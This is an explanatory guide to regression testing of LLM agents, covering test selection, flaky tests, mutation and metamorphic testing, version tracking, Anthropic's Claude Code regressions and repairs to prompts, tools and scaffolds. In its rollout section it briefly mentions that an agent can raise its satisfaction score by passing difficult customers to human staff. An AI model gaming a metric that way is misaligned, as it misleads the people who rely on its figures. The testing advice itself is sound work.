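When a change could affect everything, developers can run a sample of the tests to estimate the score on the whole suite. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 31,779 traces from 58 runs of coding benchmarks to look for good samples.

Random samples can be badly wrong. In the experiment with different models, a typical random 5% sample was off by 20 percentage points on its worst run, and the worst sample was off by 47. Ayyad and colleagues instead grouped the tasks by how many earlier runs had solved them and sampled from every group. This cut the typical error by about half when the same agent ran again, but by only about a third when the model had changed. A test's history is therefore less informative after a model change, but still worth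 using.

Their full method also uses the traces. It removes phrases that give away the result, such as "tests passed", and converts each trace into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then picks the tasks closest to each group's average. This lowered the average error by a further 3% to 11%. More importantly, the method always picks the same sample from the same data, which removes the risk of an unlucky draw. A 10% sample used about 90% fewer tokens, with a median error below 5 percentage points.

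An error that large would hide many regressions. For example, the line that Anthropic withdrew from Claude Code's prompt caused a drop of only 3% on one evaluation. Testing the old and new versions on the same sample would cancel some of the error, but a 10% sample would still leave out nine tests in ten, quite possibly including the one for the wrong refund.

A sample of tasks that estimates the score well may be poor at finding failures. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) used published results to compare 14 ways of choosing tasks on ten agent benchmarks. *Category partition*, one of the best for estimating scores, sorts tasks by features such as source, length and type, then takes one from each category in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running 100 of the 500 tasks this way cost $47 instead of $225, and the estimated score was off by 0.8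 points.

On most benchmarks, the best way to find failures was to have a language model rate each task's difficulty in advance and run the hardest tasks first. On SWE-bench Verified, a typical agent failed 53 of the 100 tasks chosen this way, compared with 27 of 100 chosen at random. Estimating the overall score from the same hard tasks gave an error of 26 points.

The advantage is much smaller per dollar because hard tasks take longer. The 100 hardest tasks cost $80 to run and the 100 random ones $45, so each failure cost about $1.51 to find with the ratings and $1.64 without them. The ratings cost about another $8, although developers can reuse them. A failure on a hard task isn't necessarily a regression, since the old version may have failed it too.

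### Running the most useful tests first

Test prioritisation carries over to agents more easily than test selection because it doesn't exclude any tests. If the order is bad, developers find out about a fault later, or miss it if they run out of money before the relevant test runs.

A reasonable score for each test is the chance that the latest change broke it, times the harm if the fault reaches customers, divided by the cost of running the test. The invented shop could estimate the chance from its last 50 changes. If b of them broke the test, the estimate is (b + 1)/52. This formula adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to the record, so that even a test that has never failed is given some chance of failing.

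| Test | Changes that broke it | Harm | Cost to run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies identity before paying | 0 of 50 | $20,000 | $4 | 96 |
| Refunds the right amount | 2 of 50 | $5,000 | $8 | 36 |
| Answers delivery questions | 5 of 50 | $200 | $2 | 12 |
| Thanks the customer | 10 of 50 | $50 | $1 | 11 |
| Handles a long complaint | 3 of 50 | $1,000 | $12 | 6 |

With $15 to spend, the developers can run the four highest-scoring tests, which cover an expected loss of about $707 (the sum of each test's chance of failure times its harm). If they ordered the tests by past failures alone, they would spend the same $15 on the tests for thanks, delivery questions and the long complaint, which cover only $111. The identity check would come last because it has never failed.

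The harm figures are guesses, and they largely determine the order. Yoo and Harman warn that weights people assign this way can be biased or expensive to obtain. Here, though, the identity check would stay first even if its true harm were only $8,000.

This method needs two changes for agents. A past "failure" should mean a confirmed rise in the failure rate, since otherwise the tests with the most random variation would always run first. Developers can also order individual trials rather than whole tests. Running five trials of every important test, then the rest, would reveal a serious breakdown sooner than starting with 40 trials of the first test.

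### Retiring tests

Some tests should be removed because they are out of date. Yoo and Harman call a test obsolete if, for example, a change in the specification has made its expected result wrong. If the invented shop decides that a person must approve every refund above $50, the test that requires a $62 refund without a handover becomes obsolete. If that test stays in the suite, a developer might wrongly change the agent to pass it.

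Redundant tests are harder to identify. The usual method lists what the suite must cover and looks for the smallest set of tests that covers it all. Finding that set exactly can take impractically long for a large suite, so programs often use a *greedy* shortcut, which repeatedly adds the test that covers the most uncovered items. Suppose the invented shop has four tests:

- Test A covers a failed lookup, an identity check and a discount code.
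- Test B covers a failed lookup and a handover.
- Test C covers an identity check and a foreign currency.
- Test D covers a discount code and a long conversation.

The greedy method picks A first because it covers three items. It then needs B, C and D for the remaining three. Together those also cover everything in A, so removing A would not reduce coverage. But A is the only test where a lookup fails on an order with a discount code, and the agent might go wrong only when both happen.

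A list of the tools each test uses would be even more misleading. The agent may call the same tools for a customer trying to trick it into an undeserved refund as for an honest customer, so the security test would look like a duplicate. Security tests are already scarce. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7% to 8% of tests covered security, performance and similar requirements.

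Yoo and Harman found conflicting evidence about how many faults a reduced test suite misses. In a study of ten Unix programs, reducing the most thorough suites removed 44% of their tests, but the suites found only 1.45% fewer faults. In a study of different programs, more than half of 1,000 reduced suites lost over half of their ability to find faults, and some found none. One possible reason is that every fault in the second study was hard to detect, meaning that fewer than a quarter of the tests could reveal it. Only 41% of the faults in the first study were that hard to detect.

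A suite built from agent incidents is closer to the second study, since each test was added for a failure that the others didn't catch. Moving an apparently redundant test to a weekly run is therefore safer than deleting it. Nearly identical tests are better candidates for deletion. If two refund requests differ only in the customer's name, the invented shop could drop one and add its trials to the other's, which would measure the failure rate just as precisely.

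### Flaky tests and retries

In ordinary software, a flaky test is mostly a nuisance. Bhardwaj cites research finding that 2% to 16% of test failures in large projects were flaky. The causes include timing, shared data and test order. In the invented shop, a grader might read the payments database before a refund has gone through, or one test might leave order 4815 marked as refunded when the next test starts.

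Mixed results are far more common for agents. Asgari and colleagues note that in Terminal-Bench 2.0, about a third of the pairings of one agent with one task had both passing and failing runs. Developers who set aside every test with mixed results would lose a large part of their suite, including the test for the wrong refund.

Many teams handle flakiness by retrying a failed test and accepting the change if any attempt passes. If the agent fails with probability p and gets up to r attempts, it passes this check with probability 1 − pʳ:

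| True failure rate | Passes with 1 attempt | With up to 3 | With up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 27.1% | 41.0% |

The original refund bug happens in 10% of ordinary runs, so a test that passes if any of three attempts succeeds would block only one in a thousand changes that contain the bug. Even with the lookup forced to fail, seven out of eight checks would pass, although a real refund gets only one attempt. Rerunning a failed test is fine if the developers count every result, including the failures, as they would when checking a whole suite for false alarms.

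A retry is also justified when something outside the agent broke the trial, such as an outage at the model's provider. The developers should write down in advance which errors qualify, and count how often they occur. If a new version times out more often because it writes much longer messages, the agent caused the extra timeouts, so they don't justify a retry.

A flaky test in *quarantine* still runs but can no longer block a change. This is sensible while somebody repairs a faulty test environment, but dangerous if the variation comes from the agent. Two checks can help identify the source. The first runs the reference solution, a fixed script with no model, 100 times in the test environment. If it fails in, say, 8 of those runs, the environment or the grader needs repair. The second runs the grader repeatedly on one saved trial. If its verdict changes, the grader is unreliable. If neither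 check finds a problem, the variation most likely comes from the agent, and the test should stay in the suite with a limit on its failure rate.

### Breaking the agent to check the suite

A test suite may pass because the agent is good or because the tests are weak. *Mutation testing* helps show which by adding small faults on purpose and counting how many the suite catches. Chawla and Koul did this with the code of six repaired tools, but much of an agent's behaviour comes from things other than code. Bhardwaj therefore proposes four kinds of mutation, for prompts, tools, models and the context the model reads. The invented shop could delete the prompt's sentence about failed lookups, swap two fields in the refund tool's description, use a weaker model, or cut the first message from long conversations.

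Deciding whether a test has caught a mutant is a statistical question. Suppose the agent gets the refund wrong in 5% of trials when the lookup fails, and deleting the sentence raises this to 50%. If the developers count the mutant as caught when at least three of ten trials give a wrong refund, they will catch it about 95% of the time. The same rule would wrongly flag the intact agent about 1% of the time.

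Running 20 mutants on 200 tests ten times each takes 40,000 runs, so it makes more sense to try each mutant only on the few tests that should catch it. Bhardwaj lists mutation testing among the checks that can run on old traces without using extra tokens. That could work for testing a grader, for example by changing $62 to $4,815 in a recorded payment and checking whether the grader flags the error. Mutated prompts, however, need new runs.

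A mutant can survive even when nothing is wrong with the tests. If the invented shop deletes a sentence from its prompt and every test result stays the same, either no test covers the situation or the sentence has no effect. The developers can find out which by writing a test for the situation the sentence describes, ideally before anyone shortens the prompt.

Mutants are also a better way to identify redundant tests than a list of covered tools. If two tests catch exactly the same mutants, removing one is less risky. Yoo and Harman describe an experiment with ordinary programs that reduced test suites by more than 30% this way. For agents, the reliability of this comparison depends on the choice of mutants, because two tests that catch the same ten mutants may still differ on a fault that a new model introduces later.

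### Testing without a known answer

The refund test is easy to grade because the developers know that the customer paid $62. For many tasks, such as summarising a month of complaints, nobody has a single correct answer to compare with. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this problem by changing the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. Huo and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for testing agents, along with *property-based testing*, which checks rules that should hold for every input. One such rule is that a refund never exceeds the payment.

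For the invented refund agent, some useful pairs of requests would be:

| Change to the request | What should happen to any refund paid |
|---|---|
| A different order number for the same purchase | Stays the same |
| The customer paid twice as much | Doubles |
| The customer adds a greeting | Stays the same |
| Two separate orders instead of one | Equals the sum of the separate refunds |

The first pair would expose the original bug even if nobody knew the price, because the agent would refund $4,815 for one order number and $5,920 for another. If the lookup always fails and the agent issues a wrong refund in half of runs, at least one run in a pair will produce a wrong refund 75% of the time. If the other run ends in a handover, which shouldn't in itself count as a violation, there is no second amount to compare, so the developers may need several pairs to see the mistake.

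An agent can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be consistently wrong. If it always refunded $60 on a $62 order, changing the order number would not expose the error. Metamorphic tests are therefore a weak substitute for a known answer, but a good way to turn one incident into many test cases.

Because of randomness, a summary of complaints can differ between runs even if the input doesn't change, so adding a greeting may not have caused a difference that appears afterward. The developers need to run both inputs several times and compare how often the summaries include something important, such as the most common complaint.

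### When stand-ins replace too much

Ordinary software tests often use mocks to avoid slow or unreliable services. This makes the tests less flaky, but a mock can also replace the part that would have failed. Citing Hora and Robbes, Chawla and Koul say that tests with many mocks can be less effective at checking real interactions. Their own tests had the same weakness when they replayed every boundary.

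A mock can also hide a bug by omitting the detail that triggers it. Suppose the invented shop's real lookup tool fails with the message "No price found: 4815", and the number at the end leads the model to use it as an amount. A developer who writes a mock from memory might have it return "Lookup failed" instead. The agent would then pass every trial even though the bug remained.

When developers use a mock tool to test the model's decisions, they should copy a real error message word for word and compare the copy with the live service's messages from time to time. If the shop's programmers change the message to "Order 4815: price unavailable", the old mock will keep testing the agent on a message it no longer receives.

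## Tracking fixes across model and scaffold versions

Suppose the invented shop gives its support agent a new model, and the number of passing tests rises from 160 to 170 out of 200. That looks like a modest improvement, but the individual tests changed much more than the total:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 145 | 15 |
| Old version fails | 25 | 15 |

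The new version fixed 25 of the 40 tests that used to fail, a fix rate of 62.5%. It also broke 15 of the 160 that used to pass, a regression rate of 9.4%. The shop would much rather release a version that fixed ten tests and broke none, even though its score would be the same.

The *recurrence rate* is the share of fixed failures that come back in any later version. If the shop fixed 30 failures in a year and 6 came back, the recurrence rate is 20%. Comparing each version only with the one before it would hide these recurrences, because a returning failure looks like any other newly broken test. A high recurrence rate suggests that the fixes are fragile or that somebody keeps undoing them.

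### Changes that are only noise

If every test passes 90% of the time, single runs of two identical versions disagree on 18% of tests (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In a suite of 200, that means about 18 apparent fixes and 18 apparent regressions, for a fix rate of about 90% and a regression rate of about 10%. The 15 broken tests in the example could therefore all be noise, and the net gain of 10 is weak evidence of improvement (a paired test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.08).

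Noise can also look like a change at the provider. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent infrastructure change as the cause, but with so few runs, sampling variation could explain the difference just as well.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked old and new versions of two open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Comparing a single answer from each version missed 42% of the questions whose results had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. Qwen's overall score rose by only 2.8 points, but among the questions that neither version almost always got right or wrong, 47% improved and 39% got worse.

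The invented shop could run each test ten times per version and report a regression only if passes fall from at least 8 to at most 5. If each of its 200 tests passes 90% of the time, this would produce about 0.3 false regressions per comparison, instead of 18 with one run per version. However, it would catch a real fall from 90% to 50% only 58% of the time, so tests for costly mistakes need more runs.

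### What to record

To calculate these rates, developers need the result of each test on each version of the agent. For the invented refund test, with a lookup that always fails, a short version of the record might look like this:

| Version | Model | System prompt | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Original | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | A | Adds a sentence about failed lookups | 2 of 40 |
| 3 | B | Same as version 2 | 1 of 40 |
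| 4 | B | Shortened by a new developer | 19 of 40 |

The failure has come back in version 4, and the shortened prompt is the most likely cause because the model stayed the same. If the shop had changed both at once, it would have to test the new model with the old prompt and the old model with the new prompt to separate their effects.

The full record should also include the tool definitions, scaffold code, model settings, time limit, test environment, grader version, number of unresolved trials and a link to the traces. If the agent answers from a collection of documents, the record should include the collection's version too. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed regression suite after changes to the model or prompt and after major updates to the document collection.

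*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco et al., 2026) describes how the bank Nubank versions each part of an agent's prompt separately, such as its general instructions, step-by-step procedures and tool descriptions. This makes it easier to trace a failure to one part and repair it. According to the paper, changing one step of a procedure also doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. Skipping the full retest seems risky, because a small prompt edit can affect many unrelated tasks.

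Nubank also keeps separate baseline results for each model, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit the next. When Gupta and colleagues switched an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, it stopped looking up customer data before answering, which GPT-4.1 had done without being told. Adding one instruction to the prompt fixed the problem, and the new agent then did better on every evaluation except the one for concise replies. Testing GPT-5 only with the old prompt would have made it look worse than it was.

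### When the tests change

A score also depends on the tests. Suppose the invented shop's old agent passed 80% of trials, and the developers then repaired several graders that had rejected good answers. They run both agents with the repaired graders, and the new agent passes 86% while the old one passes 88%. The new agent is probably worse, even though its score is higher than the old agent's original 80%.

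Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They repaired 28 of its 89 tasks, released the result as version 2.1, and ran 19 agents on both versions. Individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, and some agents' rankings shifted by as many as three places. The repairs helped some agents more than others, and the two weakest scored lower on the new version, perhaps because most of the repaired tasks were hard ones they could rarely solve anyway.

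In 12 of the 28 tasks, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the benchmark's release. Rerunning the reference solution catches such a change if the change stops the solution from working or passing. The invented shop could do this every night without calling the model.

Even the time limit can change a comparison. With GPT-5.4 under the standard limit, the Codex scaffold scored about 20 points higher than the Terminus-2 scaffold. Most of that gap came from Terminus-2 being slower, since it disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long. Developers who change a time limit should therefore also rerun the old agent under the new limit.

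If only the grader has changed, developers can often run the new grader on saved traces and final database states, which takes very little compute. If the test environment has changed, they need new trials, because the agent might have acted differently in it. Developers can't run new trials of the old agent once the provider retires its model, so they should run it on the current suite before then. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbering each release of a test suite, storing a checksum for every task, and publishing what changed.

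### Negative flips

The idea of counting newly broken cases predates AI agents. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI system's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors on those patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make worse decisions.

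In one experiment, paid workers played a game in which they judged whether objects were defective. They could accept an AI's advice or work out the correct answer at a cost. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced new kinds of error, workers did worse than they would have with the old AI, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

Bansal and colleagues defined a *compatibility score*, the share of previously correct cases that stay correct. The regression rate is 1 minus this score. When they used more data to train a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, its overall performance improved, but it got 60% of its previously correct cases wrong.

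*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a newly broken case a *negative flip* and divides the number of negative flips by the total number of cases. In the example of 200 tests, this would give 7.5% instead of 9.4%. Published rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

Later work found negative flips in language models too. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), changing only the training random seed caused negative flips in up to 3.56% of cases. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when an update improved overall performance only slightly.

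*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied six updates to small open models, all of which raised average accuracy. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, a regression rate of at least 8%. The paper also tested possible warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, but none predicted regressions across all tasks and updates.

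*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied regressions in a coding agent rather than in models answering single questions. A second agent repeatedly edited the coding agent's scaffold and recorded which tasks it expected each edit to fix and which it might break. Ten rounds of edits raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. The second agent predicted about half of the tasks that its edits fixed, but it was much worse at predicting regressions. Only 5 of the 43 regressions it predicted happened, and it failed to predict 40 others. Some of these regressions may have been noise, since each task was run only a few times. Even so, a developer's guess about what an edit might break is a poor reason to skip the rest of the test suite.

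### Small regressions that add up

*HarnessX* (2026) also improves scaffolds automatically, and it rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it could already solve. Each task gets two attempts and counts as solved if either succeeds, so this check can miss large regressions. An edit that lowers the chance of success on a task from 95% to 70% would still pass 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²).

Such losses added up. On 103 research tasks, an agent using GPT-5.4 peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round of edits but fell to 49.5% by the end of the fifteenth. In a telecoms customer-service test, another agent's score rose from 89.5% to 100% as *HarnessX* added reminders to the agent's instructions. But later reminders conflicted with earlier ones, and the sixth cut the score from 94.7% to 80.7%.

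Developers are more likely to notice gradual regressions if they compare each new version with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one. If ten releases in a row each lower a test's pass rate by one percentage point, comparisons between consecutive releases are unlikely to detect the decline, but the total drop of ten points from the fixed version is much easier to see.

### The Claude Code complaints

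In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less capable |
| Old reasoning removed after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive because of a bug |
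| New limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse at coding |

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and the third began after both had ended. Because the changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

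The first change resulted more from a misjudgement than from a gap in testing. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster, and the company wrongly thought most users would prefer it.

The second was a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to remove its older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. But it also removed older reasoning on every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the reasoning behind its earlier choices.

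This bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. A regression test would need a session that has been idle for over an hour, which developers can simulate by moving the clock forward. It would also need at least two turns after the idle period, because removing the reasoning on the first turn was intended.

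Anthropic called this a corner case, but it was common for some users. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the company's account and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Developers can check how long real sessions last and how often people return to them before deciding which cases are rare.

The third change was the prompt line that shortened final replies and limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic found the resulting 3% drop only when it removed prompt lines one at a time and ran broader evaluations. The drop appeared with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic says the line hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes.

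The traces also contained signs of trouble. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude Code had shifted from researching first to editing first. We can't tell from the audit how much each change contributed, but the ratio of reading to editing would be easy to monitor.

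Anthropic announced several changes to how it works:

- More employees will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and the company will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review, and instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model.
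- Changes that could make the agent less capable will have a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.
- Its automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. In a later test, Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug when it had this context, while Opus 4.6 did not.

### Testing a prompt line by line

*Ablation* means removing one part of a system to measure its effect. To ablate a prompt, developers run the suite on the full version and then once with each line removed in turn, so an 80-line prompt needs 81 runs.

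Small effects take many trials to detect. If a line lowers the pass rate from 90% to 87%, detecting it takes about 2,400 trials of each version, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the effect. Testing all 80 lines this way would take nearly 200,000 trials, or somewhat fewer if every version runs the same tests. It makes sense to remove lines in groups first, then test individual lines only in the groups whose removal changes the pass rate.

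Ablation can also make useful lines look useless. Suppose the invented agent's prompt contains both "Never guess a price" and "If the lookup fails, hand the case to a person." Removing either line might change nothing because the other still prevents the mistake. Deleting both would bring back the $4,815 refund, so the final prompt needs its own test.

Even prompt additions that sound sensible can do harm. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested general rules and other additions on two small open models. With one model, adding general rules to the user's message reduced correct, properly cited answers from 26 to 9 out of 30. Stricter instructions about the output format improved results on a different task, extracting structured data. The 30 cases were variations on a smaller handwritten set, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other questions.

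### Gradual rollout and monitoring

A fix that passes the suite still has to work for real customers. In a *gradual rollout*, developers first give the new version a small share of the traffic and increase it if nothing goes wrong. Nubank starts at 1% to 5% and monitors customer satisfaction, errors, transfers to human staff, and how many customers solve their problem without human help. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can improve its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to human staff, so developers need to look at these figures together.

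Versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent that did better in offline evaluations also tended to have more satisfied customers. However, this comparison covers only about ten versions, and the team had used the evaluations to exclude unpromising ones.

Suppose the invented shop receives 2,000 refund requests a day and sends 5% of them to the repaired agent. The price lookup fails in about 20 of those 100 requests. The old agent would try to pay the wrong amount in about 10 of these 20 cases, while the repaired one should do so in about one. The developers can tell within a day or two whether the repair is working. The old agent serves as the control because it runs on the same days and customers are assigned at random.

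The grader from the regression test can also check these live refunds. The limit in the refund tool should be in place first, because going back to the old version prevents further mistakes but doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out.

It helps to decide in advance what will stop the rollout. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests automatic triggers such as alerts about leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool calls. Averages can hide problems that affect only some users, as with Claude Code's idle sessions. If 5% of sessions go idle and their success rate falls from 90% to 60%, the overall rate drops by only 1.5 percentage points. Reporting idle sessions separately shows the full 30-point drop.

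Monitoring has to continue after every customer has the new version. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) notes that new tools and user behaviour keep changing the work an agent receives, so a test that passed earlier may no longer apply. For the refund repair, the developers should also count how often the price lookup fails. A month without a wrong refund is good evidence that the repair works if the lookup failed 600 times, but almost none if it failed twice.

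## Using failure categories to change prompts, tools and scaffold code

After a few months, the invented shop has many failed traces. It makes more sense for its developers to group the failures and look for a change that repairs a whole group than to write a new rule for each one, since the system prompt would soon consist mostly of special cases. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) warns that a single failed run mixes random slips with real faults in the scaffold, so a rule based on it may guard against a problem that would never have come back. As such rules build up, they also start to contradict one another.

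### Grouping failures by cause

Suppose the developers sort 54 failed traces by what went wrong for the customer and by how the agent got there:

| Cause | Wrong refund | Wrong delivery date | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on a missing value | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Uses out-of-date information | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Mixes up two orders | 7 | 2 | 5 |

"Wrong refund" is a poor category for choosing a fix because its 24 traces have three different causes. About the only change that addresses all three is a vague instruction to be careful with refunds. "Acts on a missing value" has 26 traces and a more specific fix. Every tool should clearly indicate when it found no value, and the scaffold should block any action that needs the missing value. This could also prevent 14 made-up delivery dates, which a developer looking only at refunds would have missed.

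The symptoms are still useful for estimating harm and writing graders, since a grader has to catch a wrong refund whatever caused it.

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) automates this kind of grouping. Its system labels each failed run with the reason the grader rejected it, the agent's underlying behaviour, and how that behaviour contributed to the failure. It groups runs together only if all three labels match. Two runs that time out can therefore be in different groups, for example if one agent kept repeating a broken command and the other never stopped exploring.

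Some groups of failures can't be fixed in the scaffold. Shah and Kathrotia suggest blaming the scaffold if the model had the right idea or succeeded on a retry, but a tool rejected its format or the scaffold dropped an earlier instruction. If the tools work, the model has all the information, and every retry fails, the model probably lacks the ability. The invented refund agent handles half the failed lookups correctly, so it has the ability, and a clearer message might well be enough.

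Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers a tool that sorts failed traces into categories and proposes a fix for each. In *Improve AI agent quality with Bits Evals*, Hoover and Bevilacqua-Linn leave engineers to decide which categories matter most. Engineers should also read a few traces from each category, because language models often pick the wrong step when diagnosing a failed run.

### Deciding what to repair first

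Zhang and colleagues rank groups of failures by size and by how likely a scaffold change is to help. For a business, harm matters too, so a reasonable score is the money a repair would save each month divided by the work the repair requires.

Suppose acting on missing values costs the invented shop $10,000 a month, and five days of work would prevent 80% of that. The repair would save $1,600 a month per day of work. Mixing up orders costs only $3,000 a month, but half a day of work would prevent half of that, saving $3,000 a month per day of work. The smaller problem should be fixed first, because delaying the large repair by half a day costs about $133, while delaying the small one by five days costs about $250.

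Adding a sentence to the system prompt takes a minute, but it requires running the whole test suite, so the change may take more work in total than adding a limit inside the refund tool.

### Five places to repair the refund

The shop could prevent the $4,815 refund in several places:

| Repair | What it guarantees | Main costs and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent in the prompt never to guess an amount | Nothing, though mistakes may become rarer | The model reads it in every run, so it can change unrelated behaviour |
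| Write a clearer tool description or error message | Nothing, though mistakes may become rarer | The model reads the description in every run, but the error only after a failed lookup |
| Make the refund tool reject amounts above the sum paid | No refund through this tool exceeds the payment | Refunds that are too small still go through |
| Make the scaffold retry a failed lookup | The agent sees an error only after every attempt has failed | Slower replies, and no help in a long outage |
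| Require human approval | No refund goes out without a person's consent | Staff time, and people make mistakes |

The refund tool's limit depends on an accurate record of what the customer paid. If the tool gets that record from the same lookup that has just failed, it has nothing to compare the $4,815 with. It must then reject the refund, because treating a missing price as "no limit" would repeat the agent's mistake in code.

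The tool's rejection message also affects what the agent does next. If the tool returns only "Rejected", the agent may try another invented amount. If it returns "This order cost $62", the agent can complete the refund, but it might then start refunding the full price to customers who are owed only part of it. Returning an instruction to hand the case to a person avoids both problems.

If lookups fail independently, one retry cuts wrong refunds from 10% to 2% of requests, and a second cuts them to 0.4%. But retrying is safe only for tools that read information. If a payment goes through but its confirmation gets lost, a retry could pay the customer twice.

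If a person had to approve every refund, the shop would need about 67 hours of staff time a day, assuming 2,000 requests a day and two minutes for each. Requiring approval only after a failed lookup reduces this to about 13 hours. Someone who approves hundreds of correct refunds may stop checking them properly, so the approval screen should show the price paid next to the proposed refund.

The limit and the clearer error message work well together, because the limit alone prevents the large loss but leaves the customer without a refund.

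### Changing text or changing code

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads an agent's failed traces and changes the agent's scaffold. On GAIA2, a set of assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone, changes to text repaired 58% of failures and changes to code repaired 55%. But the text changes broke 17% of the cases that had worked, while the code changes broke 8%.

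This is consistent with text changes having a wider reach, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the system chose which kind of change to try and may have used different kinds for different problems.

When Park and colleagues removed the system's list of possible repairs and its schedule for trying them, the system made 91.5% of its changes to text. A coding agent asked to fix failed traces may have the same bias, so it's worth asking explicitly for changes to the tools and control code.

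Code changes can have broad effects. In one version of the experiment, the system added a tool for progress messages and redirected the agent to it whenever the agent used the ordinary message tool. Since the agent sent messages in many kinds of task, the regression rate rose from 8% to 22%.

A good scaffold change takes effect only when the problem it addresses occurs. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an improved scaffold that keeps the original prompts and adds code that, among other things, warns the agent if its submission contains no source-code changes.

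Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. The invented shop should therefore try removing its reminders about failed lookups when it changes models. It should keep the refund limit, which adds almost no overhead and protects against mistakes that a better model might still occasionally make.

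### Improving tools from traces

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) explains how to use traces to find badly designed tools. Many calls with invalid inputs suggest a tool needs a clearer description or better examples. Many redundant calls may mean it returns too little at a time.

When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, the model kept needlessly adding "2025" to its searches, which made the results worse. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description. It also reports that small changes to tool descriptions helped Claude Sonnet 3.5 reach the best score at the time on SWE-bench Verified.

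Changing names and formats can also reduce errors. Anthropic recommends calling an input "user_id" instead of "user", and found that Claude retrieved information more accurately when tools replaced long random identifiers with meaningful names or simple numbers. In the refund bug, however, a simple order number looks too much like an amount. If the invented shop wrote its order numbers as "ORD-4815", the refund tool could reject one that the agent entered as an amount. The model might still drop the letters, so the shop would still need the limit.

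Anthropic also had Claude improve the tools. The company ran an agent on realistic tasks based on its internal work, pasted the transcripts into Claude Code, and asked for changes. The revised tools did better on held-out tasks than even those its researchers had written by hand. Agents can explain what confused them, but Anthropic warns that what they leave out can be more important, so developers still need to read the tool calls.

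### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate the whole cycle for prompts. For the invented shop, it would work like this:

1. Run the current prompt on a small batch of support requests.
2. Give a language model the prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback from the graders, such as "refunded $4,815 on a $62 order".
3. Ask the model to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
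4. Run the new prompt on the same batch, and discard it if the score doesn't improve.
5. Score a successful prompt on a separate, larger set of requests and add it to the pool.
6. Choose a prompt from the pool and repeat until the budget runs out, then keep the one with the best average on the larger set.

The larger set matters because small batches are unreliable. If a batch has three requests that each pass half the time, a rewrite that doesn't change the pass rate will still score higher than the old prompt about 34% of the time.

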